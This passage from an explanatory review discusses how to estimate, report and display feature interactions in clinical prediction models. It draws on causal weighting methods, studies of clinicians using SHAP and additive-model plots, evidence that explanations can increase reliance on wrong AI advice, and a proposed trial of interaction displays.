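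When a trial isn't possible, researchers can estimate these effects from ordinary patient records, although they have to assume that the records include all the important confounders. VanderWeele describes a method that gives each patient a weight. If T is the treatment, Q the other variable and X the recorded confounders, the weights are:

- for effect modification, P(T | Q) / P(T | Q, X)
- for causal interaction, the same weight multiplied by P(Q) / P(Q | X)

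Patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them receive more weight, which balances the treated and untreated groups. A second weight does the same for Q, but it is needed only if the claim involves changing Q as well as the treatment. The researchers then fit a regression with a product term to the weighted data.

Newer methods use machine learning to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people. *CAS* (2026) then divides this variation among the features, the way SHAP divides a prediction. In data on 5,099 people from a Pennsylvania study of bonuses for unemployed workers, the features that explained the most variation in the bonus's effect included sex and having one dependant. SHAP ranked the features differently for a model that predicted the outcome itself. A feature can therefore be important for predicting who will do badly but of little use for predicting who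 will benefit from treatment.

### Do the plots at least generate good hypotheses?

Researchers often defend interaction plots as a source of hypotheses. Zhao and Hastie say the plots can suggest causal hypotheses for a more carefully designed study to verify, but shouldn't replace randomised trials. Caruana and colleagues similarly describe their model as a window into the data that helps researchers find questions to investigate further.

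The pneumonia study supports this defence. Its plots revealed two suspicious patterns, for chronic lung disease and chest pain, that experts had missed for almost 20 years. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* even uses such distortions as evidence. If risk suddenly falls when a laboratory value passes a round number, doctors may be starting treatment there, and patients just below that number might benefit from it too. According to the study, confirming this would take prospective research.

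The defence is weaker when the hypotheses are about biology. The errors are systematic because good care consistently makes high-risk patients look safer than they are. Hypotheses from these plots could therefore direct attention away from the patients who most need treatment. Researchers also don't always stop at a hypothesis, as the pain treatment advice in the Chinese depression study showed.

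The plots are therefore more useful for forming hypotheses about records and care than about disease. Explanations involving records and care are also easier to check, so a team that finds a negative interaction between age and creatinine should first look up how doctors treated these patients, how many died before admission and whether the hospital recorded all the deaths. If none of this explains the interaction, a study of its causes may be worthwhile.

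### What a report can say

Some recent studies state the limits of model explanations. *Hidden low wellbeing among high-achieving students* says that its SHAP interaction values describe contributions within the model's prediction function, not actual psychological networks among students. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* warns that explaining a prediction "does not prove that changing the highlighted variable would change the outcome".

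Words such as "synergy", "driver", "protective" and "amplifies" suggest a causal claim, so a report should avoid them unless it has causal evidence or makes clear that it is describing the model. Even a factorial trial doesn't show how two treatments work together in the body, because, as VanderWeele notes, a causal interaction need not correspond to a biological one. The following table can serve as a checklist:

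| Evidence | Acceptable wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One network has the interaction | "In this network, raised creatinine adds 0.8 to the predicted log-odds of death in younger patients and 1.5 in older ones." | "Raised creatinine is more dangerous in older patients." |
| A second network, trained on other patients from the same hospital, has it too | "Two networks trained on different patients learned a similar pattern." | "We confirmed that age and creatinine act together." |
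| Recorded deaths follow the pattern | "Under current care, raised creatinine was more strongly associated with recorded deaths in older patients." | "Age increases the effect of poor kidney function." |
| A trial randomly assigned one treatment, and its effect differed by age | "The treatment reduced the risk of death more in older patients." | "Ageing makes the treatment work better." |
| A factorial trial randomly assigned two treatments | "Together, the treatments reduced the risk of death by more than the sum of their separate effects." | "The treatments act on the same biological pathway." |

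## Showing interactions to clinicians

Three groups of clinicians might use an interaction plot. They differ in how much time they have and what they need to decide:

| User | Decision | Suitable display |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treating one patient | Whether to act on this prediction | The predicted risk, with one sentence and one small plot if an interaction changes it a lot |
| Doctor reviewing a model before use | Whether the hospital should use the model, and for which patients | Joint surfaces and residual tables for the strongest pairs, with patient counts and separate plots for subgroups |
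| Clinical researcher | Which pattern to study next | The same plots, an overview of all pairs, and the range across retrained networks |

Research on how clinicians use explanations mostly concerns single features or images, so its lessons for interactions are indirect.

### Studies of single-feature explanations

Clinicians can read single-feature explanations accurately. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 15 nurses and 15 other healthcare providers the screen of a sepsis test, with and without SHAP values. Each person completed eight assessments based on real patients. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments (98%) and said in all 240 that the values improved their understanding of the algorithm. All 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values.

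But a clinician can read SHAP values correctly and still miss an interaction. In the four-cell example, the scores of 1.35 for age and 1.15 for creatinine don't show the 0.7 interaction. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* describes the sepsis test as a random forest with up to 22 inputs, including age and creatinine, so the test can learn interactions. Watson and colleagues' main outcomes were correct reading and self-reported understanding, not treatment decisions.

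*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured how a system's advice changed clinicians' decisions. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience prescribing blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the advice. The advice came as a result alone, a result with SHAP values, or a result with a clinical explanation, with six cases for each form. The clinicians accepted the advice most readily when it came with a clinical explanation.

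This is a good reason to explain predictions in clinical language, but an explanation that makes all advice more convincing will also make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

Clinicians can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system that shows a patient's risk over time, a list of the most influential features and a written recommendation. With it, 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists reported less mental workload (p = 0.023) and more confidence (p = 0.018), but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without it. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used the system to challenge its own reasoning, while junior clinicians used it to organise their analysis.

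Doctors and nurses may also not mind if an explanation is wrong. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units. The researchers showed them correct alerts for which two explanation methods listed or ranked the three main factors differently. The participants did not see the disagreement as a major concern as long as the alerts were accurate. So the team building a display can't rely on its users to notice a badly chosen method, such as one that reports an interaction of 0.7 as 0.175.

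Some users will need help with the numbers too. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular staff, most participants found SHAP plots intuitive after a brief explanation, but one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Participants also asked for normal ranges on the plots. An interaction value in log-odds would probably need even more explanation, so it is better to show clinicians predicted risks.

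### When explanations increase errors

Explanations can lead people to follow wrong advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this in two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one, 623 lay people looked at 12 skin images and decided whether each showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned people to see its prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap of the influential parts of the image, similar images, or text written by GPT-4V, an older language model. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

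| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations caused the most errors when the AI was wrong, but they gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. They would therefore reduce overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. This calculation counts all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than a false alarm.

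In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the skin condition in each of 12 images. This task was much harder, and without help their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the difference between this and written explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

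Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and found that medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did. But an accuracy of 11.5% also has little room to fall, so the result is weaker evidence that the doctors resisted wrong advice than it seems.

When the AI's suggestion appears may also matter. Some people saw it before making their own diagnosis, and others saw it afterwards. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, but when doctors saw the AI's written explanation first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. This measure is imperfect, because a doctor who was 11.5% accurate and ignored the AI would still get two images wrong about 78% of the time. Asking doctors for their own judgement first is still an easy precaution, and Xu and colleagues recommend it.

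Explanations can also help experts. In an experiment with radiologists, Spitzer (2026) found that step-by-step explanations from a language model improved results by 7.2% compared with a diagnosis without an explanation (P = 0.040). The step-by-step explanations also worked better than a list comparing several possible diagnoses, possibly because they give specialists specific claims to check.

None of these explanations described an interaction between clinical features, but the results are still a reason for caution because interactions are easy to turn into persuasive stories. For example, "Older patients have less kidney reserve" would make the 0.7 sound convincing even if it came from missing death records. The text is safer if it gives predictions and patient numbers, which a doctor can check, instead of suggesting a biological reason.

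### Doctors who read and edited pair plots

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a GA²M to predict deaths in intensive care and showed 12 doctors at a German university hospital eight of its plots, four single-feature curves and four pair heatmaps. After watching a ten-minute video, the doctors read values from each plot, judged three to five yes-or-no statements about it, and decided whether the model should include it.

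The doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly, counting curves and heatmaps together, and their median rating of their own understanding was "certain". Guessing would get half of the statements right, so doctors who knew two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 83%. Complex shapes, weak effects, uneven bins and outlying values made plots harder to understand.

The doctors also disagreed about which plots contradicted medical knowledge and should be left out, so one doctor's approval is not a reliable check. A GA²M heatmap shows the feature pair's contribution, not the patient's total risk, so reading it correctly is only part of the task.

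In a later study, clinicians helped decide what a model would contain. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, used data from 15,589 intensive care stays to predict whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. They limited the model to 80 curves and 20 pair surfaces so that people could inspect all of them. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on what would count as a problem, discussed every plot, and removed the problematic ones. Despite these limits and removals, the final model had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.665 for ordinary boosted trees, which people cannot inspect in this way.

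Software can make such changes easier. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a free editor for additive models that runs in a web browser. Users can import a model from InterpretML, change it, and export the result. The editor recalculates predictions immediately for up to 5,000 validation patients. It can also fit an isotonic regression, which forces a curve to keep rising or keep falling. Two physicians on the research team used it to edit models for sepsis and pneumonia, but this does not show that their edits improve care.

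Deleting a pair surface is riskier than it looks, because the effect depends on how the model divides its predictions among the plots. The earlier section on additive models gave four versions of the age and creatinine model, A to D, which all predict a 38% risk for an older patient with raised creatinine. Deleting the pair surface changes this prediction to 23% in A, 55% in B, 5% in C and 34% in D. The team should purify the model before anyone edits it, and then check how each edit changes the predictions for the affected patients.

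### A display for one patient

Suppose the network learned from the 20,000 patients in the earlier example, 50 of whom had both factors. For an older patient with raised creatinine, the display could begin with one sentence:

> This network predicts a 38% risk of death in hospital for this patient, compared with 23% if age and creatinine did not interact in the network.

A small bar chart would follow, with the number of similar patients beside each bar:

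| Age and creatinine | Predicted risk of death | Patients in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 75 or under, normal | ██ 5% | 18,050 |
| 75 or under, raised | ████ 10% | 950 |
| Over 75, normal | █████ 12% | 950 |
| Over 75, raised (this patient) | ███████████████ 38% | 50, of whom 19 died |
| This patient, without the interaction | ░░░░░░░░░ 23% | |

Below the chart, the display would state its limits:

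> These are one network's predictions for patients receiving current care. They do not show that age makes kidney disease more dangerous, or that lowering this patient's creatinine would reduce the risk of death.

The pale bar matters because the first four bars would look uneven on a probability scale even if the network were additive. The patient numbers show how little evidence there is. With 19 deaths among 50 patients, the 95% interval for the death rate runs from about 26% to 52%. These patients also resemble this patient only in age group and creatinine, so they may differ in many other ways.

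Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and the need for patient numbers came up again. Most wanted to compare a patient with the people in the training data. They also wanted information in layers, with optional detail. The first layer here could be the sentence and the statement of limits, with the chart one click away. A further layer could give the patient's creatinine value, the normal range and the predictions of retrained networks. For example, a second network with the same separate effects but an interaction of 0.5 would predict 33%.

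### What a doctor could do differently

The doctor does not need to see the interaction for most decisions about a patient. The predicted 38% already includes it, so a doctor who follows a rule such as "move patients to closer monitoring above 30%" would make the same decision with or without the chart.

The display could help a doctor who assumes that raised creatinine multiplies risk by the same amount at every age. Raised creatinine roughly doubles the predicted risk in younger patients, from 5% to 10%. A doctor who expected the same doubling in older patients would predict about 24% and might dismiss the network's 38% as an error. The display would explain the difference, but it could not show which estimate was more accurate.

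An interaction plot could also show when to repeat a test, although the doctor needs only the patient's two predictions, with the original result and with the corrected one. If the raised creatinine result is wrong, correcting it would lower the predicted risk from 38% to 12% in the older patient, but only from 10% to 5% in a younger one. A repeat test is therefore more likely to change the decision for the older patient. This doesn't require a causal claim, because only the network's input would change.

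These benefits are modest, so the display has to be quick to read and appear rarely. If a system showed ten pairs for each of 30 patients on a ward round, and each pair took ten seconds to read, the round would take 50 minutes longer. If it showed only the age and creatinine interaction, and only for patients with both factors, it would appear for one patient in 400. A sensible rule would be to show an interaction only if it has passed the replication test and moves the patient's risk across a treatment threshold.

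More detail does not necessarily increase trust either. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a system that predicts a blood-clotting disorder and explains its predictions at three levels of detail. Clinicians generally trusted the predictions, but the explanations did not change their trust. The clinicians also found the most detailed level too complex.

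Reviewing a model before use is a much better reason to plot interactions. Three reviewers who each spend five minutes on each of 100 plots would need about 25 hours in total, but they do this only once, and any error they find could affect every later patient in that group. A reviewer who noticed the −1.5 interaction that treatment caused in the earlier example could stop the hospital from using the network to decide whom to treat. A doctor who saw only one patient's low predicted risk would be unlikely to notice the problem.

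Researchers have time to read more plots and can run further checks before anyone acts on a pattern. Their main risk is following false leads, so showing them replication results is more useful than giving them a simpler chart.

### A trial of interaction displays

No published trial seems to have tested whether interaction plots improve decisions about patients. Such evidence is scarce even for single-feature explanations. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported explanation methods, but few of them linked the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

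A useful trial could randomly assign doctors to one of three displays: the predicted risk alone, the risk with single-feature SHAP values, or the risk with the interaction display above. All of them would record their own decision before seeing the display and could then change it. Each doctor would assess 12 simulated patients, so that the researchers would know the correct decision:

- **Four patients with a real interaction** that moves their risk across the treatment threshold.
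- **Four patients without an interaction**, to test whether the displays slow doctors down or distract them.
- **Four patients with a misleading interaction**, such as one caused by past treatment, for whom the network's prediction is wrong.

The main outcome would be the share of correct decisions, not trust or acceptance. The researchers would report results separately for patients with misleading interactions, because an overall average could hide an increase in errors for these patients, as it did for lay people in the skin study. They would also record how long each decision took and how confident the doctor was.

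The trial would need about 160 doctors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct decisions from 70% to 75%, assuming a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same doctor. That is about 480 doctors in total, roughly three times as many as in the skin study. About 100 doctors per group would be enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60% on the four misleading cases alone.

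A trial that measured patients' survival would need to be much larger. If the display helped doctors reduce deaths among older patients with raised creatinine from 38% to 30%, detecting the difference would take about 550 such patients per group. With one such patient in every 400 admissions, the trial would need about 440,000 admissions. A trial on real wards would therefore have to cover many interactions at once, or measure something more common than deaths, such as whether doctors repeated a doubtful test.
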